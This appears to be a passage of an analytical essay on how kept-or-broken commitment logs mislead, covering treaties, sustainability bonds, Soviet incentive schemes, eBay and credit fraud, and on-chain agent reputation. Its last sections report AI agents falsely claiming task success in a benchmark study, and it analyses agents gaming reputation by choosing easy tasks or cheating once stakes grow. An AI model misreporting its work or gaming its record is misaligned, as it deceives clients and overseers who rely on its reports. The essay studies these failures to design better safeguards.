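This disagreement may be easier to understand if compliance isn't treated as a measure of success. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) defines compliance as a match between behavior and a rule, and effectiveness as the degree to which the rule produces desired changes in behavior, so either can be high while the other is low.

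For much of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Reported compliance was nearly perfect, but the quotas changed almost nothing. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures, so the reported compliance was partly false. Chayes and Chayes note in a footnote that whale populations crashed because the quotas were too high. They still think compliance can serve as a first approximation to effectiveness, as long as people keep the difference in mind. That is hard to do with a record that shows only whether each commitment was kept.

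By contrast, most drivers exceed speed limits, yet the limits seem to slow traffic down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of drivers going over 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first months. Many of the fast drivers came from other states, perhaps attracted by the new rule, so the increase doesn't cleanly measure the old limit's effect. Similarly, Los Angeles persistently failed to meet federal air-quality standards, but its days above the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999.

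A log of these commitments would record the whalers' as kept and Los Angeles's as broken. A broken commitment is not necessarily a good sign, since an agent can fail at a trivial commitment as well as a demanding one. To tell which it was, an observer has to know how the rule compared with what the agent was already doing.

Depth can also change after the agent makes the promise. Raustiala notes that several former Soviet states met their environmental obligations perfectly because their economies had collapsed and their factories were polluting less. A depth label fixed at signing would give these governments credit for effort that the collapse had made unnecessary.

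### The same worry about AI agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from February, considers a tamper-proof ledger of completed tasks as one basis for reputation in markets for AI agents. It warns that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The paper doesn't report any agent doing this, so the warning is a prediction about incentives, much like the argument about treaties before anyone had gathered data on it.

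Besides success or failure, the ledger they describe would record the computing resources and time the agent used, whether it met deadlines and constraints, and how the client rated the result. None of these directly measures difficulty. Resource use comes closest, but an inefficient agent would seem to be doing harder work, and a dishonest one could waste computing power to give that impression. Elsewhere in the paper, they list complexity and criticality (how bad a failure would be) as separate characteristics of a task, and the ledger could add a field for each.

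Tomašev and colleagues also propose that, instead of one score, an agent carry signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents, from organizations that clients trust. Clients could also judge how an agent works, including how clear its reasoning is and whether it follows safety procedures. With credentials, an agent couldn't use errands to qualify as a legal translator, but it could still choose the easiest legal documents unless the issuer set the test. Judging the agent's reasoning is harder still because, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match what is going on inside it.

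An agent would gain a lot by padding its record in such a market. In their scheme, agents with low trust would face caps on transaction values and mandatory oversight, while agents with high reputations would work with little intervention. An agent that built its reputation on easy work would get more freedom just as it moved on to work it had never shown it could do.

### Targets that the agent sets itself

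Besides choosing easy jobs, an agent can sometimes keep its commitments easy by setting the target itself. Companies set their own targets when they issue *sustainability-linked bonds*, which are loans from investors with an interest rate that depends on meeting a goal such as lower emissions. The company states a measurable target and a date, and can spend the money on anything. If it misses the target, it pays a higher rate from then until the bond matures. *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) identified 336 of these bonds issued between December 2018 and February 2022, about 85% of which had purely environmental goals.

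These targets are public, unlike the entries in a binary record, so the bonds are a good test of whether publishing the terms is enough to stop issuers from setting themselves easy targets.

A company can make its target easy by measuring progress from an earlier year, so that cuts it has already made count toward the total. If its emissions are already 18% below that year's level, a promised 20% reduction requires only two more percentage points. Or it can set an ambitious target with a small penalty for missing it. Suppose an eight-year, €500 million bond has a penalty of 0.25 percentage points a year. If three annual interest payments remain after the target date, missing the target costs €3.75 million. If only one remains, it costs €1.25 million. If the company has a *call option*, the right to repay early, it may be able to repay before the penalty begins and owe nothing extra. In any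 of these cases, a company that would have to spend €10 million to meet the target has no financial reason to do so. Berrada and colleagues show in a model that a bond induces effort only if the penalty is large enough relative to the cost of meeting the target.

The evidence suggests that investors often fail to pay less for bonds with undemanding targets. Berrada and colleagues estimate that 36% of the bonds sold for more than they would have been worth even if the penalty had been certain. They also cite Aleszczyk and Loumioti, who found that investors generally overpaid for bonds without ambitious goals and didn't distinguish between bonds with different sustainability impacts.

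Studies disagree on how much issuers gain from this. Kölbel and Lambillon, in a study that Berrada and colleagues review, found that issuers paid about 0.215 percentage points less in yield than on similar ordinary bonds. On the invented bond above, that would save about €8.6 million over eight years, more than twice the largest penalty, so the company could miss its target and still save money. But Berrada and colleagues object that the comparison ignores the value of the possible penalty payments, which investors should be willing to pay for. Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers account for these payments and find a difference of only 0.01–0.02 percentage points, or less than €1 million on the same bond. With a saving that small, missing the target would usually lose the company money, though not necessarily enough to change what it does.

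Despite these loopholes, the companies that issued the bonds reduced their carbon intensity, which is emissions relative to the size of the business, faster than other companies did. Berrada and colleagues found that the gap after issuance was about seven percentage points a year, which is large given that the average rate of reduction was about 6%. Total emissions didn't necessarily fall, because a growing company can emit less per unit of business but more overall.

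It's also hard to know whether the bonds caused the improvement. A company that has just approved a plan to close its coal plants has an obvious reason to issue a bond, but its emissions would have fallen without it. Comparing issuers with non-issuers accounts for lasting differences between them, but not for a difference in plans that coincides with the bond. Still, the result is evidence that not all of these bonds are empty gestures.

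The cause may matter less to someone judging the company. If companies that plan to cut emissions issue these bonds and others don't, then issuing one is informative even if it changes nothing, as the fast translation service's shallow promise was. But this works only while companies without such plans stay away, and they have no reason to if they can set a target they have nearly met or one that costs little to miss.

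A binary record makes the choice of target even more important. If one company promises a 40% cut and achieves 35%, while another promises 20% and achieves it, the first promise is recorded as broken and the second as kept. A company that cares about its record therefore has an incentive to promise less, whatever it plans to do.

### Paying an agent to set an honest target

Soviet planners faced this problem on a much larger scale. A factory manager whose bonus depended on meeting a target had good reason to understate what the factory could produce. A reform that began in 1971 tried to fix this by making the bonus depend on how high the target was as well as on whether the factory met it. Weitzman worked out the mathematics of this scheme in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976).

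The planners first set a tentative target, T₀, and a tentative bonus, B₀. The factory then declares its own target, T, which can be higher or lower. This changes the bonus it can expect:

planned bonus = B₀ + β(T − T₀)

Once the factory has produced its actual output, y, the planners adjust the bonus:

bonus paid = planned bonus + α(y − T), if output is at or above the target

bonus paid = planned bonus − γ(T − y), if output is below the target

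The three coefficients must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. The factory therefore earns more for an extra unit if it promised that unit in advance, and loses more for a missing unit than it earned by promising it. The Soviet rules set α at least 30% below β, and γ at least 30% above it.

Suppose T₀ is 100 units and B₀ is 1,000 roubles, with α = 5, β = 10 and γ = 15. The factory knows that it can produce exactly 120 units.

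| Target the factory declares | Planned bonus | Adjustment after producing 120 | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | +100 | 1,100 |
| 110 | 1,100 | +50 | 1,150 |
| 120 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 130 | 1,300 | −150 | 1,150 |
| 140 | 1,400 | −300 | 1,100 |

The factory does best by declaring 120. Each unit it declares below that loses 10 roubles of planned bonus and recovers only 5 as overproduction, while each unit it declares above that gains 10 roubles but then costs 15.

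Weitzman shows that a factory uncertain about its output chooses the target it has a (γ − β)/(γ − α) probability of meeting. Here that is 5/10, so it declares the median, which usually differs from its average expectation. Suppose output will be 80, 120 or 130, each with equal probability. Declaring the average, 110, earns an expected 1,000 roubles, while declaring the median, 120, earns about 1,017. Planners who want a safer target can raise γ. With γ = 55, the factory would choose a target it had a 90% chance of meeting. A factory that dislikes risk will declare a lower target than the formula implies.

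An honest factory that can't influence its output will therefore miss its target about half the time under the original coefficients. If it met 20 independent targets in a row, the planners should suspect it of understating what it could do, because an honest factory would have about a one in a million chance of doing so. However, Weitzman notes that if making up a shortfall through extra effort costs the factory less than the penalty, it will do so and always reach its target. An honest factory could then have a perfect record, so an observer would need to know whether such effort was possible.

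The formula also assumes that the factory cares only about the bonus. If the factory also has to protect a record that shows only "kept" or "broken", it may understate its target again. In the example with three possible outputs, declaring 80 earns an expected 950 roubles and guarantees a "kept". Declaring 120 earns about 67 roubles more on average but has a one-in-three chance of a "broken". The factory will prefer 80 if a "kept" instead of a "broken" is worth more than 200 roubles to it. A client that paid an AI agent by this formula could have the same problem if a public log also showed whether the agent met its target. Logging how close the agent came to its target might work better, although that would be harder to publish without revealing terms.

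The scheme's best-known weakness appears when planners use past results to set later targets, which economists call the *ratchet*. Weitzman leaves it out of his formal analysis, but the example can be extended to show it. Suppose the planners fix T₀ for five years, then reset it to the factory's output in the last of those years, and keep B₀ at 1,000. A factory that can always make 120 units could declare and produce only 110 in the last year. It would lose 100 roubles that year, but T₀ would be 10 units lower throughout the next plan, which would earn it an extra 100 roubles a year for five years.

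Weitzman thought the reform made this problem less acute because it lengthened the time between a factory's performance and the next change in its targets. In the example, that's true for the first four years, when good results do no harm, but not for the fifth if planners look only at that year. If they averaged all five years, producing 10 units less in any one year would lower the next T₀ by only 2. The factory would lose 100 roubles that year and later gain 20 a year for five years, so it would only break even, before counting the effort it saved.

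## Low-stakes commitments followed by a costly breach

A promise to return a friend's fortune is easy to keep, since it takes only one bank transfer, but the stakes are high because breaking it is very tempting. An agent that means to cheat can keep low-stakes promises until it gets one like this. The early promises needn't be easy. A dishonest programmer might do difficult work well for years and then disappear with the first large sum a client lets them handle.

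### When a breach pays

A good record is worth money because it brings an agent more work or better-paid work. An agent that cares only about money will break a commitment when

one-time gain from the breach > future earnings lost because of it

Suppose a spotless record earns an agent an extra 10 on each of its next 50 jobs, so the record is worth 500. The agent takes 100 contracts and keeps them all, because breaking any one would gain it 5 and lose it 500. Then a client offers it a contract that it could break for a gain of 2,000. It breaks that one and comes out 1,500 ahead, even if the record becomes worthless. Its record is now 100 commitments kept out of 101, or 99%.

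Keeping the first 100 contracts was no evidence of honesty, but keeping a single contract that the agent could have gained 1,000 by breaking would have been. If honest agents keep such contracts 99% of the time and opportunistic agents keep them 10% of the time, one kept contract multiplies the odds that the agent is honest by 9.9.

One could weight each entry by what the agent stood to gain from a breach. This agent resisted temptations worth 500 in total and took 2,000, so its weighted score is 20%. That score would warn later clients, but it wouldn't have helped the client who lost the 2,000, because until then the weighted score was also 100%. That client needed to compare the 2,000 with the amounts the agent had already resisted.

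The agent may also lose much less than 500. If later clients treat a 99% record as nearly as good as a 100% record, the breach might cost it only 20 in future earnings. Any breach that gains more than 20 is then profitable, and the agent can cheat repeatedly without leaving the market.

### Smart cheaters in a simulated market

*Toward Secure Trust and Reputation Systems for Electronic Marketplaces* (Kerr, 2007) calls this weakness *value imbalance* and credits Chrysanthos Dellarocas with identifying it. In Kerr's example, an eBay seller honestly completes five $1 sales, then takes $1,000 from a sixth buyer and sends nothing. The seller still has 83.3% positive feedback.

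Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested whether cheats could profit this way. They knew of no earlier demonstration that cheats could exploit several such weaknesses in practice. Their simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers: 250 who were always honest, 250 who cheated at random on half their sales, and 250 who used the strategy being tested. There were 1,000 products, most of them cheap. All sellers charged the same price for a given product, and a quarter of that price was profit. Buyers paid in advance and learned 14 days later whether the seller had cheated. A seller who cheated shipped nothing and kept the whole price, so a $100 sale earned $25 honestly or $100 dishonestly.

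The value-imbalance sellers were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, while keeping their ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a set minimum. Kerr and Cohen tested them against five reputation systems. The Beta system, which is closest to a binary record, counts honest and dishonest sales and gives a $1 sale the same weight as a $1,000 sale. TRAVOS calculates reputation similarly, but a buyer with enough experience of a seller ignores other buyers' reports. Yu and Singh's system also puts the buyer's own experience first but uses a different theory of evidence. Tran and Cohen's system uses only the buyer's own experience. Kerr and Cohen designed the fifth system, Trunits, themselves.

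| Reputation system | Profit of random cheats | Sales of value-imbalance cheats | Profit of value-imbalance cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 63% | 80% | 126% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 155% | 225% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 136% | 200% |
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 95% | 146% |
| Trunits | 0% | 28% | 35% |

*All figures are per seller, as a percentage of the figure for an honest seller, over the second half of a 1,000-day run.*

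Under the Beta reputation system, cheating at random paid poorly, but sellers who chose when to cheat earned 26% more than honest sellers while selling 20% less. TRAVOS did worse at deterring cheating, even though its formula is similar. Kerr and Cohen think this is because buyers who had dealt often with a seller stopped listening to other buyers' warnings, so each had to discover the cheating for themselves.

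The exact percentages don't apply to real markets, where cheats seldom make up two-thirds of sellers. They also come from one example run per system, though Kerr and Cohen say results varied little between runs. In other respects, the test put the cheats at a disadvantage. Buyers always reported honestly, every buyer could hear from every other buyer, and Kerr and Cohen picked the cheats' settings arbitrarily without trying to improve them.

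### Trust in proportion to the sale

In Trunits, short for "trust units", a seller holds a balance of units that limits how much it can sell at once. In one of Kerr's examples, each unit covers $5 of sales, so a seller with 20 units can cover $100. For a $50 sale, the market operator sets aside 10 units. If the buyer is satisfied, the seller gets 12 back and can cover $110. If not, the seller loses the 10 and can cover only $50.

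With these numbers, every $5 of honest sales adds $1 to what the seller can cover. After five honest $1 sales, a seller who began with one unit can cover a $6 sale. To cover a $1,000 sale, it would need nearly $5,000 in honest sales.

Trunits did well against value imbalance because the seller's potential loss grows with the sale. In the earlier example, the agent never had more than 500 to lose, so a large enough contract would tempt it to cheat. Suppose a seller under Trunits makes a 25% profit and gets back 20% more units after each honest sale. Cheating on a $100 sale brings in $100 but destroys the units behind it. Used for honest sales, the same units would earn $25, then $30, $36 and $43.20 as they accumulate, for a total of $91 after three sales and about $134 after four. Honesty is therefore more profitable if the seller expects to make at least four sales. This threshold is the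 same whatever the size of the first sale, because the gains from cheating and from honesty both grow in proportion to it.

This also suits a market where prices are meant to stay private. The operator has to know each price, but a buyer only needs to be told that the seller has enough units.

Under Trunits, a seller who is about to leave the market can spend all its units on cheating because it has no further use for them. A seller with limited output can also end up with more units than it needs and use the surplus to cheat. For example, a workshop that makes five chairs a week earns enough extra units to cover a sixth, so it can sell one chair a week that doesn't exist.

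The worst failures in the simulation came from new accounts. A newcomer needs units to make a first sale, so Kerr and Cohen gave every new account a starting balance. Kerr had earlier advised against this in general because cheats could keep opening accounts to get more units. Sellers who opened an account, cheated until it was useless and then opened another earned 292% as much as honest sellers. Sellers who offered the same goods through many accounts earned 521% as much without needing to cheat any buyer, because buyers were more likely to pick one of their accounts. Tying trust to the size of a sale doesn't help much if anyone can get trust by opening an account.

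### One-cent sales and stolen credit

Jennifer Brown and John Morgan, of the University of California, Berkeley, found an active market for feedback on eBay. According to the university's account, *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007), 526 sellers posted 6,526 listings between June and December 2005 that seemed meant only to raise feedback scores. More than three quarters of the listings led to a sale. Over 80% let buyers purchase the item immediately for one cent, at which price the seller lost 29 cents after eBay's fees.

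At least some of these ratings came from real sales, unlike fabricated feedback. Brown and Morgan bought a one-cent ebook from three different sellers and received a three-page file that advised readers to reach a feedback score of 100 within days by buying 100 nearly free items. A log that marked the ebook sale as "kept" would have been accurate.

One seller posted 304 of these offers in June 2005, at a net loss of $87.64. Once his score reached 598, he began offering undeveloped land in the southern United States, with opening bids of $2,200 to $6,000. His feedback had been 100% positive before the land sales, but none of them earned him any positive feedback. This suggests that his customers were unhappy, though it doesn't prove that he failed to deliver the land. Under the Trunits rules above, 304 one-cent sales would have raised the value of what he could sell by about 61 cents.

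Credit fraud works similarly on a larger scale. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes how criminals invent a person, often around a real Social Security number, and apply for credit until a lender agrees. They repay on time for months or years, which earns the invented person higher limits and more accounts. Then they "bust out", borrowing as much as they can and disappearing without repaying.

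There are no reliable figures for how much bust-outs cost. The Federal Reserve report quotes a consultancy's estimate that synthetic identity fraud of all kinds cost American lenders $6 billion in 2016, an average of $15,000 a case. The Federal Reserve's *Data Strategy for Reporting Synthetic Identity Fraud* quotes the company FiVerity, which puts the average bust-out at $90,000. It also notes that lenders record many of these losses as ordinary bad debts, so any total is partly guesswork.

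*Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam*, published in 2013 by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey, described a ring that had invented more than 7,000 people and obtained over 25,000 credit cards. By January 2018, courts had sentenced all 22 defendants, according to the office's *Two Men Sentenced To Prison In International $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Conspiracy*. Confirmed losses were over $200 million, or roughly $29,000 per invented person. Bobkoff's NPR report, *Feds Bust Huge Credit Fraud Ring*, says the ring first raised its credit scores by making card payments responsibly. But it also fed false information to the credit bureaus, so kept promises account for only part of what it could borrow.

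Lenders, unlike readers of a binary record, can see how much credit a person has handled, but they still lose money this way, partly because the stakes add up across commitments. Ten cards with limits of $5,000 each look modest one at a time, but someone who plans to stop paying on all of them has $50,000 to gain. A log that listed the stakes of each commitment separately would not show that total. Trunits addresses this problem by setting units aside until each sale is complete, so a seller can't use the same trust for ten sales at once.

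### Starting small

Starting with small commitments isn't suspicious in itself. A newcomer has few other options, and it's sensible for a client to try an unknown agent on a $50 job before offering it a $5,000 one. The small job will also expose some cheats at little cost, because an agent that needs money immediately, or doesn't expect much future work, may take the $50 and disappear.

Raising the stakes gradually limits the damage from cheats who wait longer before a breach. Suppose a client doubles the possible gain from a breach with each contract, starting at 5. An agent whose record is worth 500 keeps the first seven contracts, where the gain rises to 320, and breaks the eighth for 640. The client would have lost more by going straight from 5 to 2,000.

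But increasing contract sizes gradually doesn't make an opportunistic agent honest. If the agent expects the contracts to keep growing, it may decline to take 640 now because it could take 2,560 two contracts later. Once the contracts stop growing, it will compare what it could gain by breaking one with what it would earn by carrying on. If the gain is larger, the client has only delayed the breach until it costs the most. Starting small works best when the agent would still earn more by keeping its commitments once the contracts reach their final size.

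Morgan says that one-cent listings make no economic sense unless the seller wants feedback, but this motive doesn't distinguish cheats from honest newcomers, who want feedback too. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2004), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, argue that better eBay sellers have more to gain from first building up a record through purchases, and they found data broadly consistent with their model. A seller who collects feedback through cheap transactions may therefore be planning to trade honestly for a long time.

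A better test is how far the next commitment exceeds what the agent has already handled. A client can build trust by raising the stakes slightly with each job. If the temptation instead jumps from 5 to 2,000, the agent gets a chance to exploit the client's trust, whatever it intended when it did the small jobs. A client who set the earlier jobs knows how large the increase is, but a stranger who sees only whether each commitment was kept would need at least a coarse label for the stakes to get a rough idea.

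### Agents that can replace their identity

An agent that can replace its record cheaply has less to lose from a breach than the record is worth. At 29 cents a sale, 100 points of eBay feedback would have cost about $29. If clients found a new account with that feedback as convincing as the old one, the owner would have had little reason to resist a breach that gained $500, even if the old account brought in thousands of dollars.

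In Kerr and Cohen's simulation, abandoning accounts was more profitable than value imbalance under all five systems. Cheats who never made an honest sale earned 229% as much as honest sellers under Beta and over 5,000% under Tran and Cohen's system. They succeeded partly because they advertised every product, including ones they couldn't supply, which made it harder for buyers to find honest sellers. Still, if strangers can easily get work, a cheat doesn't need to complete 100 honest contracts first.

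*Tempting the Agent* models this choice for AI agents, using theory and numerical solutions but no data from real agents. In the model, a better or longer record brings an agent more business. Each period, the agent can serve its clients honestly for a fee, or steal part of the money it handles and start again with a worse record.

A better reputation doesn't necessarily make an agent more careful, because it gives the agent more to steal as well as more to lose. In the paper's main numerical example, an agent can earn a fee of 6% of the business it handles or steal 70% of it. Suppose an agent can attract at most 1,000 of business per period, re-entry costs 50, and the agent values income next period at 90% of income now. For simplicity, assume also that records change so slowly that a new identity continues to attract little business.

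| Business per period | Value of staying honest forever | Value of stealing once and starting again |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 165 |
| 446 | 268 | 268 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 655 |

The agent is honest while it is small but steals once it handles more than about 446 per period, even though it never rebuilds its business afterward. An observer who watched it behave well as it grew would trust it most just as theft became profitable. If it valued next period's income at 95% instead, staying honest at its largest size would be worth 1,200, and it wouldn't steal at any size. The paper links this percentage to how often clients arrive, so agents with infrequent clients are more likely to be tempted to steal.

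In the model, having to start again generally deters theft better than being able to keep an old name with a somewhat damaged record, because the agent loses more. So making new identities expensive isn't enough if clients forgive one breach in a record of 101 contracts, since the thief doesn't need a new identity.

The paper's main remedy is a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In the example above, a deposit of 10% of the business handled is enough to make honesty more profitable than cheating at every size, if tying up the money costs the agent 3% of the deposit per period. The deposit can be this small because the agent would also lose future earnings by cheating. Without that loss, the deposit would have to be much larger. Kerr gives the example of a seller who charges $100 for an item that costs $60 to supply. With a $50 deposit, the seller makes $50 by cheating and $40 by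 delivering.

Deposits also have side effects. In the model, a larger deposit makes growth less profitable, so honest agents put less effort into the quality of their work. If every deposit is 10% of the job's value and is visible on a public ledger, a competitor can multiply it by ten to find that value.

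## Vague terms and self-scored outcomes

An agent loses its deposit only if somebody can show that it broke a commitment, and a log usually records a failure on the same condition. An agent can therefore improve its record without improving its work, by making its failures hard to prove. It can promise something vague before the job or judge the result itself afterwards.

If a log marks every commitment "kept" unless someone shows a breach, then

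recorded rate = true rate + (1 − true rate) × share of breaches nobody can show

Suppose an agent keeps 60 of its 100 commitments, and its clients can prove one in ten of the breaches. They prove four, and the log lists the other 36 as kept, so the agent's record is 96%. To earn that record honestly, the agent would have to break only 4 commitments instead of 40.

The effect on an observer is worse than it looks from the percentages. The table uses the invented agents from earlier. The reliable one keeps 90% of its hard commitments, and the unreliable one keeps 50%.

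| Share of breaches that clients can show | Reliable agent's recorded rate | Unreliable agent's recorded rate | 20 out of 20 multiplies the odds of reliability by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 50% | about 127,000 |
| 50% | 95% | 75% | about 113 |
| 10% | 99% | 95% | about 2.3 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

A "broken" entry still keeps its value in the first three rows. It divides the odds by five in each, because hiding breaches removes the same proportion of them from both agents' records.

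That assumes both agents' breaches are equally hard to prove. If the reliable agent promises precisely and the unreliable one vaguely, so that clients can show all of the first agent's breaches and a tenth of the second's, the recorded rates are 90% and 95%. A perfect record of 20 then divides the odds of reliability by about three. (The formula also leaves out false accusations, such as a client who denies that good work arrived because it wants a refund.)

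### Vague and flexible commitments

If an agent promises to answer urgent messages "promptly" and then takes nine hours, the client can't show that the agent broke the promise. Anyone with the timestamps could check a promise to answer within two hours.

There are sometimes honest reasons to leave terms open. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what should happen in every circumstance. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and writing down even the foreseeable cases takes time. Suppose an agent has promised to move a company's payroll over a weekend, and the bank's system fails on Saturday. Under a rigid contract, the agent must either miss the deadline or push through a risky transfer. A better contract lets it postpone the move if the company's finance director agrees. It will still be easy to tell on Monday whether the agent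 kept its word, by checking whether it finished the job or got permission to wait.

A commitment is vague if it leaves open what would count as a breach. This differs from a flexible commitment, which leaves open what the agent will do but specifies who can approve a change. A promise to "use reasonable judgment" could be vague or flexible, depending on whether someone other than the agent decides what was reasonable.

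Some experimental evidence supports letting people revise their agreements. *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, by Krupka, Leider and Jiang, reports that most participants in a game based on trust made promises and largely kept them, even at a cost, and that successful renegotiation made people more trustworthy. Marking every agreed change as a breach would discourage renegotiation. But if the log accepted changes after the deadline, an agent could record its failures as amendments, so the counterparty should have to agree to any change before the commitment falls due.

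A counterparty can understand terms well enough to act on them even when they are too vague for a judge to use. In *What happens in vagueness*, players in an economic game tried to recruit an accomplice to take money from a third player. They were more likely to send a vague message when a "cop" was watching, and the accomplice still usually went along.

### Do people see through vagueness?

Observers could protect themselves by treating vague promises as a bad sign. Two experiments suggest that people do this only partly, if at all.

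Schneider and Thomson (2026), in *Promises made, promises kept?*, surveyed 4,277 American adults about an invented candidate from each respondent's preferred party. Some read a clear promise on corporate tax breaks that matched their own view. Others read only that the candidate supported tax policies that would help the economy grow. The candidate then won a seat and voted on a bill about tax breaks.

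When he voted as respondents wanted, the wording made no significant difference to how much they liked him. When he voted the other way, they rated him an average of 4.36 out of 10 after a clear promise and 4.89 after a vague statement, compared with 6.75 when he kept a clear promise. Vagueness reduced the penalty by about a fifth. Respondents also rated him better at keeping promises after the vague statement (5.03) than after the clear promise (3.98), although he cast the same vote.

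These respondents had read the candidate's words and knew how he voted, so they could still punish him for the vote itself. People who see only whether a commitment was recorded as kept or broken know neither the wording nor what the agent did, so the agent escapes the whole penalty if nobody can establish that a vague commitment was broken.

In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) studied vague statements of fact rather than promises, but their experiment shows how listeners react when speakers can be vague. Ninety-six participants at Tilburg University played 21 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, one player, the leader, learned whether a shared project had a low, intermediate or high value, chose whether to contribute, and sent a message about the value. The other player, the follower, saw the leader's choice and message, then decided whether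 to contribute.

When the value was intermediate, each player earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did, but a follower who did not contribute when the leader did earned 100. Leaders therefore had a reason to hide that the value was only intermediate.

When leaders had to name one value, they lied in more than 70% of the intermediate cases. In 43% of those cases, they contributed and claimed that the value was high. When they could also send vague messages, that figure fell to 18%, but in 30% of the intermediate cases they said "intermediate or high" or sent a blank message. Leaders usually said so when the value was high, so a vague message suggested that it was not. The reported percentages imply that leaders contributed and sent one of these two vague messages 37 times, and that the value was high in only 11 of those cases.

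After seeing the leader contribute, followers contributed 87% of the time if the message was "high", 79% if it was blank and 71% if it was "intermediate or high". The differences weren't statistically significant, and the vague messages were too rare to give a precise estimate. Still, followers showed no sign of learning to treat vagueness as bad news, even with a history of past rounds on their screens.

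In *Lying About What You Know or About What You Do?* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2013), the same economists later compared promises with reports of past actions. The partner couldn't see whether the informed player contributed. When the project's value was intermediate, informed players failed to contribute 86% of the time if their messages were about that value. The rate fell to 67% when they could say "I contribute" before choosing, but was 83% when they chose first and could then say "I have contributed". A precise promise seems to restrain people somewhat, whereas asking them to report on themselves afterwards hardly does.

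### An owner with two wallets

An agent that is the only judge of its work can have a 100% record however badly it performs. The agent registry standard ERC-8004 bars owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can still post a review from a second address without showing that any job took place.

Xiong and colleagues calculated what it would cost to raise an agent's average rating to 90 out of 100. For the median agent on each of the three blockchains they studied, one top rating was enough. The median fee for posting it was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

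Reviews can destroy a record just as easily. The contract accepts very large positive and negative scores, and its built-in summary is a plain average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero.

Agents didn't yet have much money to gain from this manipulation. On Base, the median agent whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received only 70 cents. But that is 259 times the cost of the manipulation, and the cost doesn't rise when an agent handles larger sums.

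To look for manipulation, Zhang and colleagues traced which account had first sent each reviewer money. Shared funders linked 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base to suspected coordinated groups. A shared funder isn't proof, since unrelated people can get their first coins from the same source, and the paper calls the groups "candidate coordinated campaigns". However, the largest groups also reviewed many agents using the same scores and tags, which looks automated. On Base, one reviewer left 1,181 entries for a single agent, and only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that agents on that chain typically request.

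Removing the suspected reviewers would leave 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no feedback. Among affected agents that also had other reviews, the suspicious reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. If the suspected reviewers were all owners praising their own agents, one would expect them to raise scores on all three chains. The study is strong evidence that the feedback is unreliable, but it doesn't show how much of it is self-scoring.

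Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard:

- Define a single test for whether a registered agent is live, and attach no reputation to inactive ones.
- Give each feedback tag a fixed unit and range.
- Replace the plain average with one that resists extreme values, and cap each reviewer's influence.
- Require each review to point to a payment or an attested task, or at least report how many reviews have such evidence.
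- Make influence more expensive as the value at stake rises, for example through a deposit that a reviewer forfeits after losing a dispute.
- Group reviewers by who funds them, limit each group's influence, and extend the ban on self-review to the owner's whole group.

Requiring a payment would eliminate most of the current feedback, but it wouldn't stop a determined owner. The owner could pay the agent $1,000 from a second wallet and get the money back minus fees. The record would then show a real payment and a satisfied client. Grouping wallets by funder would catch owners who fund their wallets from the same source, but an owner could use a different source for each.

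Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve to limit the damage from fake accounts without identifying them. It allows a payment only along chains of trust that start from the client. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to members of a sham network, honest clients can have at most $20 at risk there at any time, however many accounts the network contains and however highly they rate one another. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. But the system needs some trustworthy members to begin with. Its payments also go through a public contract, so a market that wants private prices couldn't use it unchanged.

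### Agents that report their own success

Self-scoring can produce false entries even when no owner is trying to cheat, because AI agents often say they have finished a job when they haven't. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five AI agents on 108 professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. They reran the benchmark's grading code on the saved work and compared the result with each agent's final message. For 97 of the tasks, they could do this without running the agent again.

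Claude Opus 5 made confirmed false claims of success on 17 of the 97 tasks, Gemini 3.6 Flash on 27, Muse Spark 1.2 on 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 40 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 55. A log based on Sonnet's own reports would therefore have contained at least 55 false "kept" entries. In 29 of those cases, the researchers found no concrete defect, such as a missing file, and classed the false claim as milder. They also point out that a false report doesn't show that the agent knew it was false.

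Newer models may make fewer false claims. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol made clearly fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a client can't rely on another AI model to tell from the agent's report whether it's true. Sediqin and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI judges were swayed by confident language and did only modestly better than chance at spotting false claims.

Official passes had problems too. Sediqin and colleagues took 84 passes that the first benchmark had recorded and asked four things about each:

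1. Does the grading code give the same result when rerun?
2. Can one trace how the agent arrived at its answer?
3. Is the agent's report free of serious false claims?
4. Do the results stay in the same band (pass, partial or fail) when the agent repeats the task five times?

Only 19 of the 84, or 22.6%, cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 did, or 42.2%.

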